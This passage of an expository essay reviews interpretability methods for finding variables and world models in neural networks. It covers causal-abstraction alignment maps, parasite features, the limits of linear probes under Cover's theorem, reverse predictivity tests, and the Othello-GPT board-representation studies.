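A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn three kinds of map and compared them. The identity map allows swaps only between sets of individual neurons. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which is essentially a rotation. The nonlinear map is a reversible residual network, a neural network that is invertible by design. They could make it more powerful by adding or widening layers.

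Their first task was hierarchical equality. The input consists of four objects, each a list of four numbers, and the network must say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being both matched or both mismatched. Psychologists use a version of this task with shapes and faces to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer until it was over 99% accurate, and then tested it against three algorithms:

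- compute whether each pair matches, then compare the two results;
- compute whether the left pair matches, then do the rest in one step;
- copy the first object, then do everything else in one step.

With linear maps, the two algorithms that compute matches fitted well in the early layers but much worse in the third. Someone who used only linear maps might conclude that the network stores the result of each comparison early on and then discards it or merges it with something else. With the nonlinear map, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The apparent location of a variable therefore depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

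They then repeated the test on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. On a question with two possible answers, the most powerful map still reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five attempts.

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at around 50% with every type of map, even though a suitable map should exist according to the theorem. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, because further tests suggested that the trained network's activations do encode the first object. The swap is also more demanding for this algorithm, because it has to transplant a whole object, which the map must then compare with the second object, whereas the other algorithms transplant a single yes-or-no value.

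The second task, indirect object identification, used language models from the openly available Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model reads a text that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave something to". It should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The answer is B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

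Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Yet Sutter and colleagues used a nonlinear map at the middle layer to align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. Training made the fit worse for the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that such models end up with activations squeezed into a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

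These experiments prove that high interchange-intervention accuracy is poor evidence that a network implements the algorithm, because a sufficiently powerful alignment map can learn the task and supply the answers. They don't prove that random networks implement the algorithm. A random network does not solve the task, so it fails the theorem's last assumption. It also fails the definition of causal abstraction, which requires the algorithm and the network to agree when nobody intervenes. Without a swap, the alignment map and its inverse cancel out, and the untrained network produces its usual meaningless output.

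Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training, using a linear map and nonlinear maps of one, two, four and eight layers. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The eight-layer map was near-perfect throughout, even before training began, and the four-layer map was almost as good, apart from a dip at step 1,000. The one-layer and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later in training. The linear map's accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

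As the model learned, a simpler map became enough to find the algorithm in it, a change that the powerful maps concealed. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear map was tracking what the model really does, but say that they cannot turn it into a formal argument. They also point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too may have been learning the task. Using the required complexity as evidence would also require a way to measure it, which is a separate problem.

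### Existence, learning and prediction

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a map exists. Constructing the map requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every state it can reach, which they describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. When they trained the map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on another, the accuracy was low.

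This suggests accepting an alignment only if it carries over to unfamiliar inputs. But the maps in the main experiments, including those for random models, carried over to test examples they had not been trained on. The result of such a test therefore depends on how different the new inputs are, and researchers would have to choose that too. A failure on new names also counts only against the particular map learned, since a simpler map might handle them.

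Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments about rocks and walls. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps and ask whether that class needs a limit. Their example is a circuit for the equality task that stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but not whether the second pair does. If we write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, the final answer is the product of the two matches. The circuit therefore stores one match and the product of both, just as the masking robot stores a sign and the product of that sign with the parity. An invertible map recovers the missing match, but many people would hesitate to say that the circuit computed it.

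Geiger and colleagues think this hesitation is about explanation. On a common view in the philosophy of science, a causal explanation is an account of what would happen if we changed something, and an alignment map provides this perfectly. If we want to know what the circuit would output if the second pair matched, the map shows exactly how to alter the circuit to find out. They also suggest reading the proof of the theorem as a method for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm we like. But they caution, as before, that such an alignment may not help us predict new behaviour.

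Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. We should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar finding for language models by Huang and colleagues (2025). Locating causal variables with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the currency changes. But Geiger and colleagues do not propose one limit for all cases, and say the right restriction may vary with the type of system and the task.

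They also find the experiments somewhat reassuring, writing that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the interventions. That is true only for the algorithm that copies the first object. The reversible networks learned the interventions well for the other equality algorithms and for the name task.

The appeal to prediction works against the untrained language models. The name algorithm implies that the model will write "Juana", and a model with random weights will not, so the algorithm is useless for predicting its behaviour. The appeal works less well against the copying robot. Suppose unused coordinates hold +1, and the output stage and the alignment map both multiply all 16 coordinates. Then the hypothesis that the lamp follows the parity stays correct for runs of up to 16 moves, with or without interventions. If the output stage multiplied only the first ten coordinates,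 a longer run would show that the hypothesis was wrong, but only because of how the output stage works. Neither case shows whether the state holds the parity or only the moves from which someone could calculate it.

Another part of their discussion makes a preference for simplicity harder to avoid. They hold that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Imagine a network that follows the equality algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it treats as matching when they differ. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but an algorithm that includes this exception fits the network better, and under that algorithm the network makes no mistake. To call the state wrong, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm to the one that fits better.

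### False connections in linear maps

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that requiring interventions and allowing only linear maps can still mislead. They describe a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. A direction in its activations controls the number of the verb. They then add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

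An intervention can nonetheless make gender appear to control the verb, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, the value along the number direction is −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model writes "are" whenever that second value is positive. A sentence about a man gives the pair (−1, −0.5) and one about a woman gives (+1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is".

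Suppose we rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are, up to a constant factor, the sum and difference of the old ones. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. If we put the woman's sum into the man's run and keep his difference, the original coordinates become (0, 0.5). The number value is now positive, so the model outputs "are". It looks as though the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the model never reads the gender neuron.

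Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It arises whenever one direction separates the inputs by some property, another direction steers the output, and the alignment map connects the two even though the network does not. Real models often have directions that separate inputs by a property they don't use for the task, even though nobody has added a useless neuron. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a related illusion in which the steering direction stays at zero on ordinary inputs. Here, the model normally uses the steering direction.

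A thorough test would rule out the gender example. After a sentence about a woman, the model normally writes "is", whereas the supposed rule requires "are". A swap between two sentences about women would leave the state unchanged and reveal the conflict. But a parasite feature need not contradict ordinary behaviour. Suppose that a model adds two-digit numbers without ever using a carry, but one direction happens to separate sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and another raises or lowers the answer by ten. A map that linked the two directions could change the answer to 27 + 35 from 62 to 52 whenever the source sum needed no carry, just as schoolbook addition would if someone erased the carry. Testing the model on ordinary sums would not reveal the problem, because the model and the schoolbook method both get them right.

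*Parasite Features* reports that this happens in practice. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and found parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network. But their diagnosis depends on the claim that the two directions operate independently in the model, and they admit that independence is hard to define for a deep network.

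Tighter limits on the map would not reliably prevent this. The map in the gender example only rotates two coordinates, so any limit that permits rotations permits that map. Detecting the false connection would require evidence about whether the model itself links the two directions when nobody intervenes. By contrast, a limit could forbid the copying robot's alignment map, which has to multiply ten numbers. No further intervention will count against the robot, because its lamp does depend on the parity.

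Sutter and colleagues' *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers only case-by-case advice on choosing that limit. It recommends linear maps when researchers have reason to think that a network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Some networks appear to encode some variables nonlinearly, so other researchers will have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and the paper finds no principled way to do so.

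## Can a linear decoder still find too much?

Most researchers who probe networks use linear decoders, often without giving a reason. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts papers that mention this hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in their activations. The count rose from 5 by the end of 2022 to 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear tools such as probes.

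A linear decoder can't do much computing of its own, so it might seem a safe choice. It can't recover the parity exactly from the copying robot's log, because that would require multiplying ten moves. But it can recover the number of the cell:

cell = 5 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀) / 2.

When the robot steps right at moves 2, 5 and 9, the moves add up to 4, and the formula gives cell 3. The formula is correct on every run. If we allow all linear decoders, a robot that only keeps a log contains a perfect model of its position in the corridor.

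### Why researchers chose linear decoders

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear decoder at each layer of an image classifier to predict the image's class, without changing the classifier itself. In the classifier ResNet-50, the decoders' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the end.

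The later layers cannot carry more information about the class than the pixels do, so the improvement must come from how the network arranges that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as rows of code. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

Researchers had practical reasons for using linear decoders. The last layer of a classifier is linear, so a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how close that layer's activations are to a form the last layer could use. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, and a poor result is more likely to come from the representation than from the fitting. A linear decoder for a yes-or-no variable also needs only one weight per activation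 and a constant. Lee and colleagues add a reason from research on language, where Hewitt and Manning limited their probe to linear maps so that it could not learn to parse sentences by itself.

Even with one weight per activation, a linear probe can be large. The first layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million activations per image. Alain and Bengio found that a single probe could take up more storage than the whole network, so they used a random subset of the activations. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs might overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

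Linear probes have less theoretical support than their popularity suggests. According to Lee and colleagues, the main proofs that training favours linear structure apply only to a language model's final layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

### How many labels can a linear decoder fit?

A linear decoder for a representation with *d* activations has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers, which are the *d* weights and a constant. Making it output a chosen value for each of *N* states means solving *N* equations in *d* + 1 unknowns. If *N* is at most *d* + 1 and the states are in general position, a solution exists whatever values we choose. General position means that the states do not line up in special ways, such as three of them lying on one line in a plane.

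With two activations, a straight line can produce all eight possible yes-or-no labellings of three such states. With four states at the corners of a square, it can produce only 14 of the 16 labellings, because it fails when the two "yes" states are at opposite corners. The masking robot is in this situation, since its two active coordinates are equal when the cell is even and opposite when it is odd.

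A layer with 4,096 activations can therefore fit any labels at all on 4,097 states in general position. The labels could come from coin tosses. Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. The number of labellings that a linear decoder can produce is

2 · [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The geometry is much older, and Cover and Efron trace the theorem behind it to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

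With 4,096 activations, a linear decoder can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 states, so a perfect fit to 4,000 labels is no evidence of a world model. At 8,194 states, it can fit exactly half of the labellings. The approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that this share falls very quickly beyond that point. At 10,000 states it is less than one in 10⁷⁰, so a perfect fit to that many arbitrary labels would be extremely unlikely.

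We can see the same problem in the copying robot, which has ten active coordinates. Take eleven logs, one in which the robot never moved and ten in which it took a single step, each at a different time. The parity is +1 for the first log and −1 for the others. A linear decoder gets all eleven right by computing

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀ − 9,

which is 1 for the first log and −1 for the rest. But after two steps the formula gives −3, although the cell is even. If we use the sign of the result as the answer, the decoder is right for only 513 of the 1,024 possible logs. This is why researchers have to test a decoder on states that they did not use to fit it.

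Whether a variable is linear in a network therefore depends on the data as well as the network. Lee and colleagues define the claim only for a given model, layer, feature and input distribution, with a stated error tolerance. This makes the claim refutable but not necessarily interesting, since the formula for the cell number satisfies the definition with no error.

### A robot that computes everything

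The expanding robot, a fourth and more extreme example, has a state of 1,024 numbers instead of 16. For every subset of its ten moves, it stores the product of the moves in that subset (the product of the empty subset is 1). One coordinate holds *x*₃, another holds *x*₂ · *x*₇, and another holds the product of all ten moves, which is the parity.

Every function of the moves is linear in this state. With only two moves, for example, the expression

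(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₁ · *x*₂) / 4

is 1 if both moves were steps to the right and 0 otherwise. The same works for ten moves. The 1,024 products are uncorrelated with one another when the moves are random, so none of them is a combination of the others, and a function on 1,024 possible runs has only 1,024 values to match. A linear decoder can therefore recover every variable that an unrestricted decoder could find in the copying robot's log. Yet nobody trained the robot, and its wiring would be the same if the ten signs came from a weather station.

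Testing on new runs helps here, but oddly, tightening the decoder class then makes the parity easier to find. Suppose we fit a linear decoder to half of the possible runs, using the smallest weights that fit. The states for any two different runs are at right angles, so nothing fitted to one run carries over to another, and the decoder outputs zero on every new run. Now suppose the decoder may read only a single coordinate, which is a far smaller class. After 20 random runs, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that any coordinate other than the right one has matched the parity every time. We would almost certainly choose the right coordinate and decode the parity correctly on every later run.

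The expanding robot computes the parity itself, whereas with the copying robot the decoder did so by multiplying the moves. But the expanding robot also computes everything else, so we learn nothing from finding the parity about how it organises information about the corridor. Limiting the decoder can't fix this, because the indiscriminate computation happens in the representation.

### Random features

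No real network could store every product, because the list doubles with each move. But a network with random weights can approximate the list for many variables. Alain and Bengio had already noticed that an untrained network's layers reduced a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why this happens and ask what further evidence a linear probe needs.

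They use a classical result about random features, which are functions of the input drawn at random without regard to any task. Suppose we want a linear decoder to recover *k* variables from *d* random features, with a total squared error of at most *ε*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, such a decoder exists if

*d* ≥ *k* *K*² *R*² / (*ε* *δ*).

Here *K* is the largest value a feature can take, and *R* measures how complicated the variables are relative to the features. The proof works like an opinion poll. Each variable equals a weighted average over all the features we might have drawn, so a large enough sample gives nearly the same average. Doubling the number of features halves the expected error.

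With smooth random features, *R* is small for a variable that changes gradually with the input, such as the position of an object in a picture, but it can be enormous for one like parity, which flips whenever any single move changes. The proposition is therefore most worrying for the smooth spatial variables that people often look for as evidence of a world model.

### Predicting the activations from the variables

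Kutluozen and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations for input *x*, and let *z*(*x*) be the environment variables, rescaled to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. The network has a linear world model of these variables if

*f*(*x*) = *W* *z*(*x*) + *μ* + *e*(*x*),

where *W* is a fixed matrix, *μ* is a constant, and the remainder *e*(*x*) is uncorrelated with the variables and has little variance compared with *W* *z*(*x*). In other words, the variables must account for most of the variation in the activations. An ordinary probe requires only that we can recover them from somewhere within it.

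Three proposed tests can each show that a network lacks a linear world model of the chosen variables, but passing all three does not prove that it has one. Reverse predictivity fits a linear map from the variables to the activations and measures how much of the activations' total variance the map explains. Spectral concentration takes the directions in which the activations vary most, as many as there are variables, and measures how well the variables predict the activations along them. The transfer test fits an ordinary probe under one condition and tries it under another, such as a different style of drawing.

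Reverse predictivity gives sensible answers for the four robots:

| Robot | Can a linear decoder recover the parity exactly? | Can it recover the cell number? | Variance in the state explained by the parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | no | yes | 0% |
| Tracking | yes | no | 100% |
| Masking | no | no | 0% |
| Expanding | yes | yes | 0.1% |

The parity scores 0.1% because it accounts for one of the expanding robot's 1,023 varying coordinates. However, a low score may only mean that the network represents many things, so Kutluozen and colleagues also compare the score with a ceiling, the largest share of the variance that any equal number of directions could explain. The expanding robot's coordinates all vary equally, so no single direction can explain more than 0.1%, and the ratio of the parity's score to the ceiling is 1. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting this ratio beside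 the raw score rather than in place of it. For the expanding robot, the ratio alone would hide how little of the variance the parity explains.

The raw score has a weakness too, because it depends on scale. If an engineer multiplied the expanding robot's parity coordinate by 100 and made the lamp divide by 100, the parity would explain 91% of the variance, even though the robot would hold the same information and behave in the same way. Giving every coordinate equal variance would undo this rescaling. When Kutluozen and colleagues did that with a real image model, its score hardly changed.

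The tests were tried in a simulation where the right answer was known. Two random numbers represented the state of the environment. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled them, and a small neural network received the result. For networks with random weights, the forward *R*², which is the share of the two numbers' variance that an ordinary probe predicts, approached 1 once the networks had about 100 neurons per layer. The reverse *R*² levelled off near 0.2. Networks trained to report the two numbers also had a forward *R*² of 1, but at 1,024 neurons per layer their reverse *R*² was 0.99 if training penalised large weights and 0.78 if it did not.

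The other two tests separated the networks less well as the width grew. Spectral concentration in random networks rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024. A probe fitted to states near the centre of the range also worked increasingly well at the edges, even when the weights were random. The gap between 0.99 and 0.78 is hard to interpret as a difference in what the networks model, since both networks output the two numbers perfectly. It may have more to do with how compactly each network stored them.

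For their main experiment on real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and tried to recover the 12 numbers that gave their positions. They tested six pretrained vision transformers, and in all six the positions explained more of the variance than in the same architecture with random weights. These are the averages over two drawing styles for one of them, DINOv3-B/16, which learned from images without labels, along with the same measurements on shrunken copies of the images themselves:

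| Source of the numbers | Forward *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Reverse *R*² as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training adds structure aligned with the positions but leaves the models far from a linear world model. The comparison with random weights supports this. The comparison with pixels gives weaker support, because raw pixels score about as well as the trained model in reverse and better forwards. The problem is worse on simpler pictures. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of single objects against plain backgrounds, the reverse *R*² was 0.11 for trained DINOv3, 0.67 with random weights and 0.84 for raw pixels. So a random network that stays close to its input can score highly without having learned anything.

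Transfer between drawing styles is better evidence that DINOv3 learned something. With a decoder that used an average over image patches, changing the style lowered the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the model with random weights. But for CLIP, which learned from images and captions, the trained and random versions transferred almost equally well.

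Larger models did not come closer to meeting the strict definition. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, forward *R*² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse *R*² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. This may be because larger models represent more things, so each accounts for a smaller share of the variance. The result also suggests that we should not expect a capable general-purpose network to have a linear world model of any short list of variables.

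Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can also come from a faithful but curved encoding. If a robot stores its compass heading as a point on a circle, the heading can be recovered perfectly, but a linear function of the angle in degrees explains only about 30% of the variance in the point's two coordinates. Describing the heading by its sine and cosine instead raises the figure to 100%. The result therefore depends on how the researcher writes the variable down. For two of the six combinations of model and benchmark checked in the paper, changing how the variable was written reversed the ranking of the trained and random networks.

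Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) make the same reversal for models of speech and text in *Beyond Decodability*, and call it an encoding probe. They predict a model's activations from several sets of features together, then remove one set and measure how much worse the prediction gets. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These figures don't show which matters more to the representation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. With the encoding probe, they found that speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity.

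After Shen and colleagues trained the model further to recognise speakers, its top layers encoded almost nothing else. An ordinary probe could still pick out speech sounds from those layers with some success, although speech sounds explained very little of the variance. Encoding probes can also separate correlated features. In BERT, grammatical features improved the prediction even when the probe already had word information, so the words alone could not explain why grammar was decodable. One bias of the method is that a feature set with more numbers in it may appear to contribute more.

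Neither version of the reversed probe shows what a network uses. A vacuum cleaner's position could account for only 2% of the variance in its network's activations, and the network could still steer entirely by that 2%. Low reverse predictivity is good evidence that a variable doesn't organise the representation, but it does little to show that the variable is absent.

### Was the variable already in the input or the output?

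The pixel results raise an objection that applies whichever way we run the probe. If a simple decoder can find the positions in the image, finding them in the network's activations tells us little about the network. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a world model to be "learned". If *g* comes from a class of simple functions on the activations, we choose a corresponding class of simple functions on the input. The model is learned if no function *h* in that class satisfies

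*h* = *g* ∘ *f*₁.

With linear decoders, the tracking robot's parity counts as learned because it is not a linear function of the moves, but the copying robot's cell number does not count because it is. By the same standard, a linear probe on DINOv3 has not shown that the network learned where the cartoon figures stand.

A linear decoder can find a model in the data itself. Li and colleagues' first example is a table of how often words appear near each other in text. Linear projections of such tables give a rough model of gender and of which capital belongs to which country. They add that this example uses only the few directions in which the table varies most. A full table has so many columns that, by Cover's count, some linear projection would almost certainly match any small model. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that language models contain linear representations of where places are and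 when things happened, but Li and colleagues think that more work would be needed to show that the language models learned them.

Their other example comes from dynamical systems. Suppose a system's state consists of *n* numbers, but we observe only one at each step. By a theorem of Takens, under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive observations are enough to reconstruct the whole state smoothly. A swinging pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed, so five readings of a single quantity should be enough. If a network trained to predict the next reading contains a smooth copy of the pendulum's full state, it may only have stored the last five readings. The copy is generally nonlinear, so this matters most when the decoder class includes more than linear functions.

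Li and colleagues also want to exclude variables that the task forces a network to compute. If a network's job is to report the sentiment of a text, it is no surprise to find the sentiment inside. They call a world model "emergent" if no simple function *h* of the output satisfies

*h* ∘ *f*₂ = *g*.

Other authors use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, but Li and colleagues mean something different. If the tracking robot has a lamp that lights in even cells, the parity of its cell is not emergent, because we can read it from the lamp. If we disconnect the lamp and the robot outputs nothing about the parity, the parity becomes emergent, although the robot's memory has not changed. We can therefore use the condition to judge whether finding the variable should surprise us. It is less convincing as a requirement for containing a world model, and Li and colleagues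 keep it separate from their basic definition.

Both conditions require us to match a class of simple functions on one space with a class on another, which is difficult when the spaces differ in size. In the cartoon experiment, a full-size image has 150,528 numbers and its DINOv3 summary has 768, so a linear decoder on the pixels has almost 200 times as many weights as one on the summary. If the images were in general position, the pixel decoder could fit any labels on 150,529 of them, and each drawing style had only 10,000. For any probe, some linear function of the pixels would then match it on those images, so no model would count as learned. Testing on unseen images makes the comparison fairer, but the pixel decoder still has far more freedom.

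Conversely, the expanding robot turns ten numbers into 1,024. Its parity is linear in the state but not in the moves, so it counts as learned. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the network's first part, *f*₁, with a random function that produces the same number of activations, then testing whether a decoder from the same class can still reproduce the variable. If it can't, the network has probably done something significant to its input. They adapted this check from Hewitt and Liang.

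This detects the problem with the expanding robot. A random function that assigns 1,024 numbers to each of the 1,024 possible runs will almost certainly put the runs in general position, so a linear decoder can fit the parity exactly. For the tracking robot, a random function assigns only 16 numbers to each run, and the chance that a linear decoder can fit the parity is negligible.

But the answer depends on what kind of random function we draw. Suppose we ask about the copying robot's cell number. A function that gives every run 16 unrelated random numbers destroys the simple relation between the moves and the cell, so the robot's plain log will look impressive by comparison. The log will look trivial if the function instead takes 16 random weighted sums of the moves, because these preserve the relation. Li and colleagues do not specify which kind to use.

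## What does a linear decoder miss?

The masking robot stores a random sign *s* and the product *s* · *p*, where *p* is the parity of its cell, so no linear decoder can read *p* reliably. Neither stored number alone carries any information about *p*, so the best linear regression outputs zero for every state and explains none of the variance in *p*.

A threshold helps a little. Suppose a decoder adds the two coordinates and answers "even" if the total is above 1:

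| *s* | *s* · *p* | Total | Decoder's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | even | even |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | odd | odd |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | odd | odd |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | odd | even |

The best linear threshold gets three of the four equally likely combinations of the two coordinates right. Multiplying the coordinates gives the right answer every time. So does taking the absolute value of their sum and subtracting 1, which a neural network can do with two neurons.

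A definition that allows only linear decoders therefore implies that the masking robot does not contain the parity. This conclusion has some merit, because a component that only takes weighted sums can't use the parity until another component has combined the two coordinates. Geiger and colleagues also warn that lax mappings may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

But the robot might maintain its state by writing *s* into both coordinates at the start and flipping the sign of the second at every step to the right. The tracking robot does the same with its single coordinate, except that it always starts from +1. Both robots discard the log and keep a running result. It is hard to accept that one contains the parity and the other doesn't because of a difference in the starting sign. Linear decodability may show whether the next layer can use a variable directly, but here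 it does not reliably show whether the robot has computed that variable.

A linear decoder can recover *s* · *p* perfectly, since it only has to copy a coordinate. Someone who decoded whether the parity agreed with the robot's initial signal, rather than the parity itself, would conclude that the robot had a linear world model. Researchers encountered almost the same situation with a board game.

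### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only lists of moves, such as "A4", and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

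Memorising games could not explain this. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with one opening move, a quarter of all possible games, the network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Someone who always guessed "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

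| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (two layers) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe found little evidence that training had given the network a model of the board. The nonlinear probe recovered the board very accurately from the trained network but did badly on the random network, so it could not have computed the board from just any record of the moves.

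Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by choosing a disc and adjusting the activations in five successive layers, using gradient descent, until the nonlinear probe classified it as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed) was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The average was even lower, 0.06, for altered boards that no legal game could reach. They concluded that the representation was causal and "nonlinear in an essential way".

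### Black and white, or mine and yours

Later work overturned the second half of that conclusion. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. This makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because the rules are the same for both colours and which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

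Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares of the Othello board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. In the same tests, linear probes for black and white never got above 75%, while nonlinear probes for black and white reached 98.7%.

The interventions also became simpler, since adding a single direction to the activations at each layer was enough to turn "yours" into "mine", with an average of 0.10 errors. Nanda and colleagues could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older gradient method.

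We can see why the labels matter by writing the colours as signs. Let *b* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then *m* = *b* · *t* is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and

*b* = *m* · *t*.

If the network stores *m* and *t*, a linear decoder recovers *b* poorly for the same reason that it can't recover the parity in the masking robot. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had combined "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour". He fitted linear probes for black and white to odd-numbered moves only, where *t* never changes, and they were almost perfect. They also worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves if he flipped their answers. Black and white were therefore linearly decodable on odd and even moves separately, but not on all moves together.

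Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected the representation to be nonlinear. Olah's correct prediction is evidence that looking for linear structure is a good research strategy. It doesn't follow that the definition of a world model should require a linear decoder, because the original linear probes were misleading as long as the researchers used their own labels.

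Nanda and colleagues give another example, a hypothetical network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between them. Squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, is a linear function of this neuron, but distance is not. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

Limiting the decoder would achieve very little if we could relabel variables freely. In the diagram of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, relabelling moves the multiplication by *t* out of the decoder, *g*, and into *φ*₁, the map from the world to the model, but the total amount of computation stays the same. With free relabelling, we could say, for instance, that the copying robot has a linear model of its cell number, and leave the reader to work out whether the number is even. A researcher who tries many ways of writing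 down a variable and reports the one that works is in effect using a larger decoder class than the one stated.

The relabelling in Othello is easier to defend. It takes one multiplication, applies to all 60 playable squares in the same way, and follows from the rules of the game. Some of the network's attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier moves) also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which is separate evidence for the relabelling. These are all reasons to prefer one description of the network over another, but none of them depends on the decoder being linear.

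Later work has mostly extended the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that in deeper models the linear encoding of the board generally improves from layer to layer, and that changing the encoding affects the predicted moves only at certain layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, because earlier studies had mostly used small GPT-2-style networks. With enough games, the models predicted single moves well, and the paper presents its probing results as more direct evidence that they learn the board. Testing more architectures makes it less likely that the Othello-GPT result was a fluke, but does not settle how to label the squares.

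The board also doesn't fully explain what Othello-GPT does. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues found that the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the full board correctly. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. They suggest that the network contains several mechanisms, some of which don't need the full board.

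### Sequences stored at different scales

A linear decoder can fail even with better labels. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a fixed list of numbers as they go. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, then repeat them. The variables to recover were the symbols at each position.

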